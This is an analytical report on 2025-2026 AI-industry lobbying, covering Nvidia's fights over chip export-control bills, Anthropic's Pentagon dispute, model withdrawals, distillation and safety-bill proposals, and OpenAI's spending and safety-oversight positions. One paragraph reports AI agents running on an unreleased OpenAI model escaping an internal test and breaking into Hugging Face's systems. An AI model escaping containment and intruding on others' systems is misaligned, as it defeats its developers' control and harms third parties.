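Gregory Allen, who worked on AI weapons at the Department of Defense and now runs the analysis firm Decision Tree Research, disagrees. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), he argued that China has great difficulty making comparable chips because the United States also restricts the machines used to make them. Allen said that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China anyway, and that some were at military AI research organisations.

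The smuggling means that some chips reach China despite the controls, as Huang's argument would suggest. But buyers wouldn't take the risk and pay smugglers if Chinese chips were nearly as good, so the controls are probably withholding something valuable. The worry that the controls will help Chinese chipmakers in the long run is harder to dismiss, because a protected home market gives those companies customers while they catch up.

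Anthropic opposes Nvidia on export controls. In March 2025 it urged the Trump administration to strengthen them and extend them to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits for China, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. It also wanted to lower the number of chips buyers in a middle tier of countries could get without a licence, then the equivalent of 1,700 of Nvidia's H100s. Stricter controls would serve the national security aims Anthropic cites, but they would also help it commercially, because it buys computing power and competes with Chinese AI developers.

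### The GAIN AI Act

Nvidia won its biggest fight of 2025, over the GAIN AI Act. Senators put the bill into their draft of the defence authorisation bill in early September. It would have given American buyers first claim on advanced AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025). Before exporting such a chip, the seller would have had to certify that:

- American customers had been offered it first;
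- no American orders were waiting;
- the export would not delay American orders or reduce the manufacturing capacity available for them;
- the foreign buyer was not getting a better price or better terms;
- foreign buyers would not use the chips to undercut American competitors abroad.

The Department of Commerce would have had to refuse the licence if any certification was missing. A chip could qualify as advanced by having a total processing performance of at least 2,400. This figure is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation's inputs, so a chip that performs 150 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 2,400. The September draft also covered exports to allies, but by December the proposal applied only to China and other countries under arms embargoes.

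Nvidia maintained that its foreign sales did not deprive American customers of chips. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that advanced chips were scarce, so each one sold abroad left one fewer for American researchers and companies. Carson is right in the short run if Nvidia can sell everything it makes. Nvidia's position is more plausible over several years, since foreign orders can pay for additional production.

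Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the bill, which would have given them priority over Chinese buyers. Anthropic also lobbied on the bill, according to Axios. It was presumably in favor, given its request for tighter controls.

The White House sided with Nvidia and lobbied against the GAIN AI Act. On 3 December 2025 Huang met Trump and then Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee, and Congress left the act out of the final defence bill that week. Huang called the decision wise and the act "even more detrimental to the United States" than the diffusion rule, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*. Although he opposed the act, he accepted its aim, telling reporters the same day that American companies should get the best chips, get the most of them and get them first.

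### The Chip Security Act

To combat smuggling, the Chip Security Act would direct the Department of Commerce to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Officials could then find out if, for example, a shipment meant for Malaysia ended up in China. The bill's House sponsors include Democrat Bill Foster and Republican Bill Huizenga.

An industry group that includes Nvidia objected that tracking was untested and might not be technically possible. Executives also warned that mandatory tracking would put foreign customers off American chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The requirement would also affect Microsoft and OpenAI, which are trying to build data centres overseas and would have to use tracked chips there. In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD asked for changes to the bill.

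Nvidia has since weakened the objection that tracking may be technically infeasible by selling a product that does it. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power, would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can show where processors are, so that the US government can check. This is less than the bill would require, because it covers only one kind of customer and Nvidia could drop the policy later.

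### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling chips at least as advanced as Blackwell to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, including in sales that the government might otherwise approve. It would also give Congress more power to oversee export licences. Republican Senator Jim Banks, who had also championed the GAIN AI Act, introduced the bill with Republican Representative Brian Mast. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, is a cosponsor.

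Nvidia and AMD made this bill their main target in September 2026. They asked the Trump administration to press Congress to remove the chip provisions from the defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, which summarises a Politico report. The article says they wanted changes to the provisions rather than an end to all China controls, so they may have been willing to accept a milder version. Anthropic also listed the bill's export controls in its third-quarter report.

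For 18 months, the bill's statutory ban would prevent Nvidia from winning permission to sell Blackwell chips to China by lobbying the administration. The bill may seem to change little for Nvidia, since it would not cover the older H200 and Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips. But Trump had earlier suggested that he was open to selling China a weakened Blackwell. Without a statutory ban, Nvidia can hope to change a president's mind or a department's licensing policy, and Teter was in constant touch with the officials responsible.

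### Chips that Chinese companies use from abroad

A Chinese company can rent time over the internet on chips in Singapore or Malaysia. Traditional export controls apply to shipments, so they may not stop this. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Department of Commerce require licences for remote access, as it does for exports.

By early December congressional leaders had not chosen the bill for the defence package, but the AI OVERWATCH Act now serves much of its purpose, with provisions against Chinese access to advanced chips through overseas data centres. Republican Senator Dave McCormick backed the provisions and the White House helped add them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

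The Department of Commerce introduced its own rule without waiting for Congress. The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that month. Eastland called it a first step towards keeping Chinese companies away from clusters large enough to train advanced models.

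Nvidia accepted the rule and went somewhat further. At the end of November it announced that it would apply the new requirements worldwide and that it supported writing remote-access rules into law, according to Профиль's *Nvidia объявила об усилении контроля за использованием своих чипов*. It also created posts for a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice-president for intelligence and national security.

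### The 2027 defence bill and Huang's testimony

In December 2026, Congress was about to pass three bills: the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. The MATCH Act mostly concerns companies that make chipmaking machines, such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. It would push their governments to restrict sales to China, and would let Washington impose controls if those governments refused.

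All three were attached to the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027, because Congress has passed such a bill every year for half a century and few members want to vote against it. The House nevertheless passed its own version narrowly, by 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate's version included the chip measures, so the outcome depended on negotiations between the two chambers, the stage at which Nvidia had won the year before.

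This time Nvidia's position was much weaker. In November, Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought Nvidia's chips. US officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence and are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Beijing rejects the espionage claim, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang left his post on 12 November, but the board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump intervened. Democrats had won control of both chambers in the midterm elections, partly by campaigning against the AI industry.

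On 3 December Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. He had declined an invitation from Warren earlier in the year, but had dined privately with Republican senators, according to a statement by the committee's Democrats. Two days before the hearing, he had answered questions from two House committees for almost twelve hours. Mast, who chairs one of them, told reporters that Huang most often answered that he didn't know or couldn't recall, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

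Huang told the senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics". He now believed smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, but he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. In November 2025 he had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found no diversion. When Warren asked whether that had been true, Huang replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

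Lobbying came up several times at the hearing. In her opening statement, Warren accused Huang of having "lobbied hard" to kill the chip provisions in the previous year's defence bill (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She also cited $1 million he had given to Trump's inauguration and $25 million Nvidia had pledged towards the new White House ballroom.

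Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the GAIN AI Act, and that Huang then endorsed its central idea at the hearing. Huang said he didn't know the details of the bill and didn't remember calling it detrimental. Banks's count of lobbyists is fair, but $5 million is roughly what Nvidia spent on all its lobbying in 2025, including on energy, quantum computing and competition policy. The trade section of Nvidia's report for the fourth quarter, when Congress dropped the bill, didn't mention it by name. Quiver Quantitative's copy lists the Chip Security Act and the defence bill, "including S.A. 3505", a Senate amendment.

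Shortly before the hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, approved adding the three bills to the final defence package. According to Eastland's unnamed sources, this was the last approval the bills needed to be included, and they had changed little in the negotiations. The largest concession went to makers of chip equipment, which could apply for permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so completely. As of 4 December, both chambers still had to pass the package and Trump had to sign it.

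### 6G, quantum computing, competition and responsible AI

Nvidia's third-quarter report also covered 6G mobile networks, quantum computing, competition policy and responsible AI design, according to UA.News. The company's interest in mobile networks dates back to at least early 2024, when its two outside firms lobbied on "next generation wireless communications".

Competition policy could become the most important of these issues. Nvidia has 80 to 90 per cent of the market for chips that train AI models, and the Justice Department has been investigating it under antitrust law, according to Legis1. Nvidia's in-house lobbyist Flynn Rico-Johnson used to work for Senator Amy Klobuchar, a leading advocate of stricter antitrust rules for technology companies, and for the Federal Communications Commission, which decides who may use the radio frequencies that 6G will need.

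## Anthropic: model restrictions, distillation and safety rules

Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Meta spent about a hundred times as much in the same quarter. By the third quarter of 2026, Meta was spending less than three times as much as Anthropic, and most of that change came after the start of 2025.

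| Quarter | Anthropic's spending | Dealings with the government |
|---|---|---|
| First of 2025 | $360,000 | Trump takes office |
| Third of 2025 | $1.01 million | Pentagon signs an agreement worth up to $200 million |
| First of 2026 | $1.56 million | Trump administration bans Anthropic from the Pentagon |
| Second of 2026 | $1.97 million | Commerce Department forces two models off the market |
| Third of 2026 | $2.11 million | Both models return |

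Anthropic spent $3.1 million on lobbying in all of 2025 and passed that amount in the first half of 2026. Growth in its spending slowed during the year, from about 50 per cent at the start of 2026 to 26 per cent in the second quarter (Quartz, 2026) and 7 per cent in the third.

Anthropic's lobbying spending roughly tripled between the quarter in which Trump took office and the end of 2025. The Washington Examiner calculated that it grew by 511 per cent over Trump's second term, but the newspaper counted from the first quarter of 2024, when Joe Biden was still president.

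### In-house lobbyists and outside firms

Anthropic's newest in-house lobbyists have mostly worked for Democrats. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic marked three of its seven lobbyists as new and listed their previous jobs. Benjamin Merkel worked for Democratic Senator Patty Murray for twelve years and then represented Biden's White House in the Senate. Justin Maturo worked for several Democratic members of the House and, from May 2024 to January 2025, for the Department of Defense. Anthony Cimino, who signs the company's reports, worked for the Financial Services Committee until 2012.

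Rachel Appleton, the company's first in-house lobbyist, had also worked for Democrats, as a lawyer in Biden's Justice Department and on the Senate Judiciary Committee. Mary Croghan, who is still on the team, was a senior Republican aide on the judiciary committee and has worked in the White House.

Anthropic's ties to the party in power come mainly from the firms it hires. By early 2026 it had paid nearly $1 million to Aquia Group and Continental Strategy, both founded by Republican lobbyists, according to the Washington Examiner. Congress.wiki's *Anthropic PBC* lists AI infrastructure, export controls and government procurement among the issues Aquia worked on. Another firm, Fierce Government Relations, started working for Anthropic on 1 November 2025, according to its registration. Anthropic has also hired two firms with Democratic ties, Tower 19, which had received about $250,000, and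 Avenue Solutions.

The Washington Examiner saw these hires as an attempt to win over whoever holds power. That is plausible, but lobbying filings list people's former jobs, not why they were hired. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, was unimpressed by the Republican firms and accused Anthropic of keeping liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda".

### The Pentagon ban

The Pentagon signed its $200 million agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, and in August Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. In early 2026 the company and the Pentagon fell out over what the military could do with Claude in classified work. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump administration officials called the company "woke", and in February the administration banned it from the Pentagon. Anthropic took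 the dispute to court.

Some other agencies still wanted to use Claude. A person quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* said these agencies were making exceptions for themselves because they did not want to be bound by "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon".

The dispute appears in Anthropic's lobbying reports. In the first quarter, the company listed military procurement, "supply chain risk" and "acceptable use policy", its term for the rules on what customers may do with Claude. In the second quarter, it added two Senate bills on military AI, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act and the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act.

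Anthropic's lobbyists reported no contact with the Department of Defense in either quarter. They took the issue to Congress and the White House instead. Anthropic's executives and lawyers presumably dealt with the Pentagon themselves, but the form only covers contacts by registered lobbyists. Legal fees for the court case don't count as lobbying expenses.

### The June withdrawal and access before release

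In the spring, the Wall Street Journal reported that government officials opposed Anthropic's plan to give more businesses access to Mythos, one of its newest models, which has strong hacking abilities, because they were concerned that the company lacked the computing power. Anthropic told Axios that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing the expansion with the government.

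On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, including Fable, over cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic shut off access to both that day. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and the models came back on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

American customers also lost access, even though export controls are meant to restrict foreigners. The rules can apply to foreign persons inside the United States, and Anthropic probably could not quickly check every user's nationality.

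According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, The New York Times reported in May that the administration was considering an executive order to set up a formal government review of new models before release, and that officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Trump's June order was milder. It called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer can refuse to take part, but it now knows that the Department of Commerce can use export controls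 against it. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

### Did these disputes raise Anthropic's spending?

The evidence is strongest for the Pentagon dispute, because Anthropic listed it in its report for the quarter when its spending rose by half. But the company was already expanding its lobbying before the February ban. Fierce had been working for it since November, and Maturo left his job in Congress in January, so Anthropic had probably recruited him by then.

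The June controls began and ended in the second quarter, so that quarter's $1.97 million includes most of the cost of negotiating over them. Anthropic reported contacting the Commerce and Treasury departments in the second quarter but not in the first. This fits Axios' account of a scramble to negotiate after the models went offline, but doesn't prove it. The form doesn't give the dates of contacts, and Anthropic also lobbies on chip exports, for which the Commerce Department writes the rules.

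Timing is the only evidence linking Anthropic's third-quarter spending increase to rules on releasing new models. Its spending rose by $140,000, about what Nvidia pays one of its outside firms per quarter. According to PYMNTS, lobbyists and policy experts told the Financial Times in July that such rules had become one of the industry's main concerns after the government halted Fable. That makes it likely that Anthropic kept lobbying on these rules, but not that they caused the increase.

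### Distillation and the BLADE Act

Infobae and UA.News mention the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Kids Online Safety Act, the Ratepayer Protection Act and an executive order renaming AI in their accounts of Anthropic's third-quarter report. They don't mention the BLADE Act, an August Senate bill on distillation, although Anthropic listed distillation in both of its earlier 2026 reports and the bill directly addresses the company's complaint about the practice.

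Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of an existing "teacher" model to give it similar abilities, often at a much lower cost. AI companies tolerate this for small, less advanced systems, but their terms of use forbid customers from copying a leading model without permission, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had started sharing information to detect such copying.

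*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants tighter export controls and says unauthorised distillation is helping Chinese companies catch up quickly. Six days after that article, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that a senior White House official had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of secretly using Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model. In September, three US security agencies warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, according to *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026).

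Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington saw it as the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. If they are right, stopping distillation would slow Chinese companies less than Anthropic suggests.

The bill's full name is the US Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026). It defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting the capabilities of a closed American model without permission in order to build or improve another model. The extraction must also do at least one of the following:

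- get around technical, contractual, identity or location restrictions;
- use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms of use that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs.

A single question to Claude looks much the same whether a customer wants the answer or training data, so the bill would let officials infer the purpose from wider patterns, such as a huge number of questions, a focus on particular abilities, several accounts working together, or activity that matches another model's development schedule.

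The Department of Commerce would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the foreign businesses that knowingly supply accounts to get around location limits. Within 210 days it would have to report to Congress, publish advice on defending against attacks, and put the offenders on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods and technology. Subsidiaries at least half owned by an offender would go on the list too. The department would also publish a list of recent attackers and give AI companies a confidential way to report attacks.

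The act would then require the president to freeze the offenders' property in the United States, unless the president certifies to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest. The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) describes this more mildly, saying that the act would "authorize" sanctions.

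The definition gives AI companies considerable power, since Anthropic could bring more conduct within it by adding a ban on such training to its terms of use. Although the sponsors talk mainly about China, the penalties could apply to any foreign person who carries out an attack. A German university that trained a model on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms could in principle face sanctions, but an American start-up that did the same could not.

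The House's distillation bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, raised a similar concern. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) called it a strong starting point but wanted changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research. According to The Straits Times, the draft covered entities in China and Russia and would have had officials consider sanctions rather than impose them automatically. The BLADE Act is broader and stricter on both points.

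Hagerty introduced the BLADE Act on 5 August with fellow Republican Tim Scott and Democrats Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto. The Senate sent it the same day to the Banking Committee, which Scott chairs. But it was not one of the three China bills that congressional leaders were adding to the defence package in December. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

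A narrower bill followed in October. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidance on countering distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

### Electricity costs for data centres

A large data centre may need new power plants and transmission lines. If the utility spreads those costs across all its customers, households pay part of the bill. The Ratepayer Protection Act proposes a standard under which the data centre would pay the full extra cost. The data centre would also have to provide financial guarantees before construction starts, so that others don't have to pay if it cancels, according to ConsumerAffairs' *House passes bill aimed at shielding consumers from data center electricity costs*.

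The standard would cover only new electricity agreements for sites that use at least 100 megawatts at their peak. State regulators would have to consider it and decide whether to adopt it, generally within two years.

The House passed the act on 16 September by 417 votes to 3. Several Republicans in close races had recently cosponsored it, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*. The majority was so large partly because the act would require little of anyone. According to Howland's (2026) *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, the research firm ClearView Energy Partners said the act would "largely reinforce" a change already under way in the states and doubted that the Senate would pass it before the midterms.

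Senator Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate's energy committee, objected to advancing the measure. He called it "basically a voluntary structure", according to ExecutiveGov's *House Passes Bill to Curb Data Center Energy Costs* (2026), and wants to require large users to pay for the grid facilities that connect them. His party takes control of the Senate in January, so a stricter bill is now more likely.

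Anthropic didn't disclose in its lobbying report whether it supports the act. The company needs a lot of new computing capacity, and the standard would make some of it more expensive. But an optional standard is better for AI companies than Heinrich's mandatory one, so Anthropic could have good commercial reasons to support the act.

### The "Super Intelligence" order and children's safety

Trump signed the order renaming AI on 29 September 2026, a few hours after a White House lunch with technology executives. It requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Agencies don't have to change existing regulations or contracts.

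Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in every field. The order changes only the name for now, because it gives "superintelligence" the same legal meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, and that meaning covers much simpler systems.

The order could still lead to a change in the law. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The proposal must also specify whether the new definition should change or replace the existing one, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. A different definition could change which products fall under laws that rely on it, so Anthropic has a reason to take an interest. But Trump signed the order the day before the quarter ended, so Anthropic either lobbied on it in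 advance or had less than two days to do so, and the order can't account for much of the $2.11 million.

The Kids Online Safety Act was probably a small item as well. It mainly covers social media, but AI provisions could affect chatbots such as Claude. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* for the second quarter lists only two lobbyists on the page for children's safety bills, and they contacted only Congress. The main AI page lists all seven lobbyists, who also contacted the White House and two departments.

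### Lobbying for rules on its own models

Anthropic says it wants more regulation of companies like itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that he would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI is moving too fast to wait for Congress. The company therefore supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols. In 2025, OpenAI and Google supported a proposal that would have effectively barred states from regulating AI. Anthropic opposed it, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

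In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). That is three and a half times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first nine months of the year. Leading the Future, a rival super PAC that wants lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million.

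In October Anthropic confirmed that it was showing members of Congress a draft safety bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review them. Evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

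The government could block a model only if it could foresee an imminent disaster, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No incident disclosed by AI companies had come near those thresholds, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

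Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading AI companies had done. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte that would let the government stop the release of dangerous models. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised outline from November would also leave states free to enforce laws at least as protective as the federal one. Anthropic's draft would override some state AI laws.

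Sacks doubts Anthropic's motives. In 2025 he accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that hurt start-ups. Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to control. A company with a large safety staff can afford tests and audits more easily than a smaller competitor.

Sacks's charge doesn't fit most start-ups. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft would cover only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. His argument is stronger for companies just above those thresholds. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue might pay about as much for evaluations as Anthropic, which took in $17 billion in a single quarter. Supporting laws against distillation and chip exports also costs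 Anthropic little, because Chinese competitors and American chipmakers bear nearly all the costs of those laws.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action makes the opposite complaint, that all the lobbying money supports no regulation and no accountability. That is unfair to Anthropic, which supported SB 53 and opposed the ban on state laws when both positions put it at odds with the White House.

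But the draft would also protect Anthropic from another withdrawal like the one in June. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other agency could suspend one. In June the department took two of Anthropic's models off the market without going to court. Under the draft, it would have had to convince a judge that Fable posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

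## OpenAI: safety oversight, antitrust protection and copyright

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, but Anthropic has spent more than OpenAI since then. OpenAI's spending has risen in every quarter of 2026 so far, and its $3.75 million total for the first nine months is already about 25% more than it spent in all of 2025.

| Period | OpenAI's in-house reports |
|---|---|
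| 2023 (October to December) | $260,000 |
| 2024 | $1.76 million |
| 2025 | $2.99 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.02 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.20 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $1.53 million |

The three yearly amounts add up to $5.01 million, matching the Revolving Door Project's total for 2023 to 2025. OpenAI spent $920,000 in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, so its quarterly spending grew by two-thirds in a year.

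In July 2025 the Financial Times published higher figures, $380,000 for 2023 and $1.8 million for the first half of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). OpenAI's in-house reports for that half-year add up to about $1.18 million. The difference is about $310,000 a quarter, close to the $330,000 that OpenAI paid outside firms in the first quarter of 2026, so the newspaper probably counted outside firms' fees twice. Its figure for the first half of 2026, $2.22 million, matches the in-house reports. The newspaper's two half-year figures therefore understate the growth in OpenAI's spending, which was 88 per cent rather than 23 per cent.

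### Lobbyists and outside firms

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* for the fourth quarter of 2025 lists four in-house lobbyists: Meghan Dorn, Justin Oswald, Chan Park and Matt Rimkunas. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reports that the company has since hired lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google, and links the hiring to fights over data centres and energy.

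Outside firms received about two-fifths of what OpenAI spent from 2023 to 2025. The Revolving Door Project lists their fees.

| Firm | 2023–2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Miller Strategies | $680,000 | $150,000 |
| Akin Gump | $640,000 | $80,000 |
| DLA Piper | $590,000 | $50,000 |
| Mercury Public Affairs | $120,000 | $50,000 |
| Hogan Lovells | $20,000 | – |

Miller Strategies has earned the most, although it started later than some of the others. Its registration for OpenAI took effect on 11 November 2024, six days after Trump won the presidential election.

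DLA Piper's team includes Tony Samp, a former senior policy adviser to Democratic Senator Martin Heinrich. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists Heinrich's CREATE AI Act among the bills, which would give researchers access to shared computing power and data. Samp's connection to Heinrich could also help OpenAI in the debate over data centre costs once Democrats control the Senate.

OpenAI's federal figures don't include its state lobbying. Its lobbying in Texas alone came to between $0.9 million and $1.7 million in 2025 and 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project. Former chiefs of staff to the governor, Greg Abbott, founded or co-founded all three of the Texas firms OpenAI hired.

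### What OpenAI reported for the third quarter

According to UA.News, OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), oversight of AI safety, and antitrust protection for sharing information. OpenAI's report for the end of 2025 was less detailed. It named no bills and listed only broad subjects such as "cybersecurity" and "copyright".

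OpenAI contacted Congress, the White House, the Commerce and State Departments and the Small Business Administration. At the end of 2025 it had contacted the Labor Department, but not the State Department or the Small Business Administration. The State Department could matter for the data centre campus that OpenAI and its partners plan in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's reason for contacting the Small Business Administration is less clear, but the company may have wanted to reassure small technology companies about its antitrust request, or to promote ChatGPT to small businesses.

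OpenAI listed no lobbying contact with the Department of Defense in either quarter. Yet it won a $200 million contract from the department in June 2025 and agreed in February 2026, after the government banned Anthropic, to supply AI for the department's classified systems. People who are not registered lobbyists probably handled those negotiations, as they presumably did at Anthropic.

### Cybersecurity evaluations and safety oversight

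A cybersecurity evaluation measures how well a model can find weaknesses in software and use them to break in. According to the Revolving Door Project, OpenAI worked with the White House on the June 2026 order that asks developers to let the government test models before release. The order left officials to decide which models need testing and which results should lead to a longer review.

In July, The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying together to extend these reviews to models from lagging competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They had also discussed how government and industry could develop a test for whether a model needed an extended review, based on its hacking ability or other skills that might threaten national security. Some of their rivals objected.

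There is a good safety argument for this, since a model that can break into computer networks is dangerous whoever made it. OpenAI and Anthropic also had a commercial reason, because a review can take up to 30 days and rivals that skipped it could use that time to catch up.

In July 2026, AI agents running mainly on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had already listed cybersecurity in its 2025 reports and worked on the June order, so its lobbying on the subject began before the incident, though Infobae described it as coming afterward.

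It did expose a weakness in the approach OpenAI had supported. A government review shortly before release cannot prevent harm that a model causes during internal testing, which may happen months earlier. Outside evaluators who work inside the company are more likely to notice the danger in time. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Amodei proposed in September that such evaluators get permanent access, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

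OpenAI has also endorsed binding rules. Its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in September that it supported the framework proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Their House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government stop the release of dangerous models. OpenAI was also open to a Senate proposal by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. That proposal would require developers of advanced models to have safeguards and would give the government a role in testing the models.

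OpenAI's support may not extend to the latest version of the House bill. Trahan's November outline would leave room for state laws, while OpenAI has asked the Trump administration for federal rules that override them.

This is a change from March 2025, when OpenAI offered to collaborate with the government in return for regulatory relief, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). But it still takes part in voluntary schemes. On 29 September 2026 it joined Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, Meta and xAI at the White House in pledging to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called the pledge "morally binding", which is weaker than legally binding.

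Existing law lets officials investigate incidents. The Alabama Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in August. Such investigations usually begin after the damage, which the House and Senate proposals are meant to prevent.

### Why a joint slowdown could break competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. OpenAI is free to slow its own research. But if it agrees with Anthropic and Google that all three will slow down, their customers may have to wait longer for better products, and none of the three has a reason to break the agreement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that opponents could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

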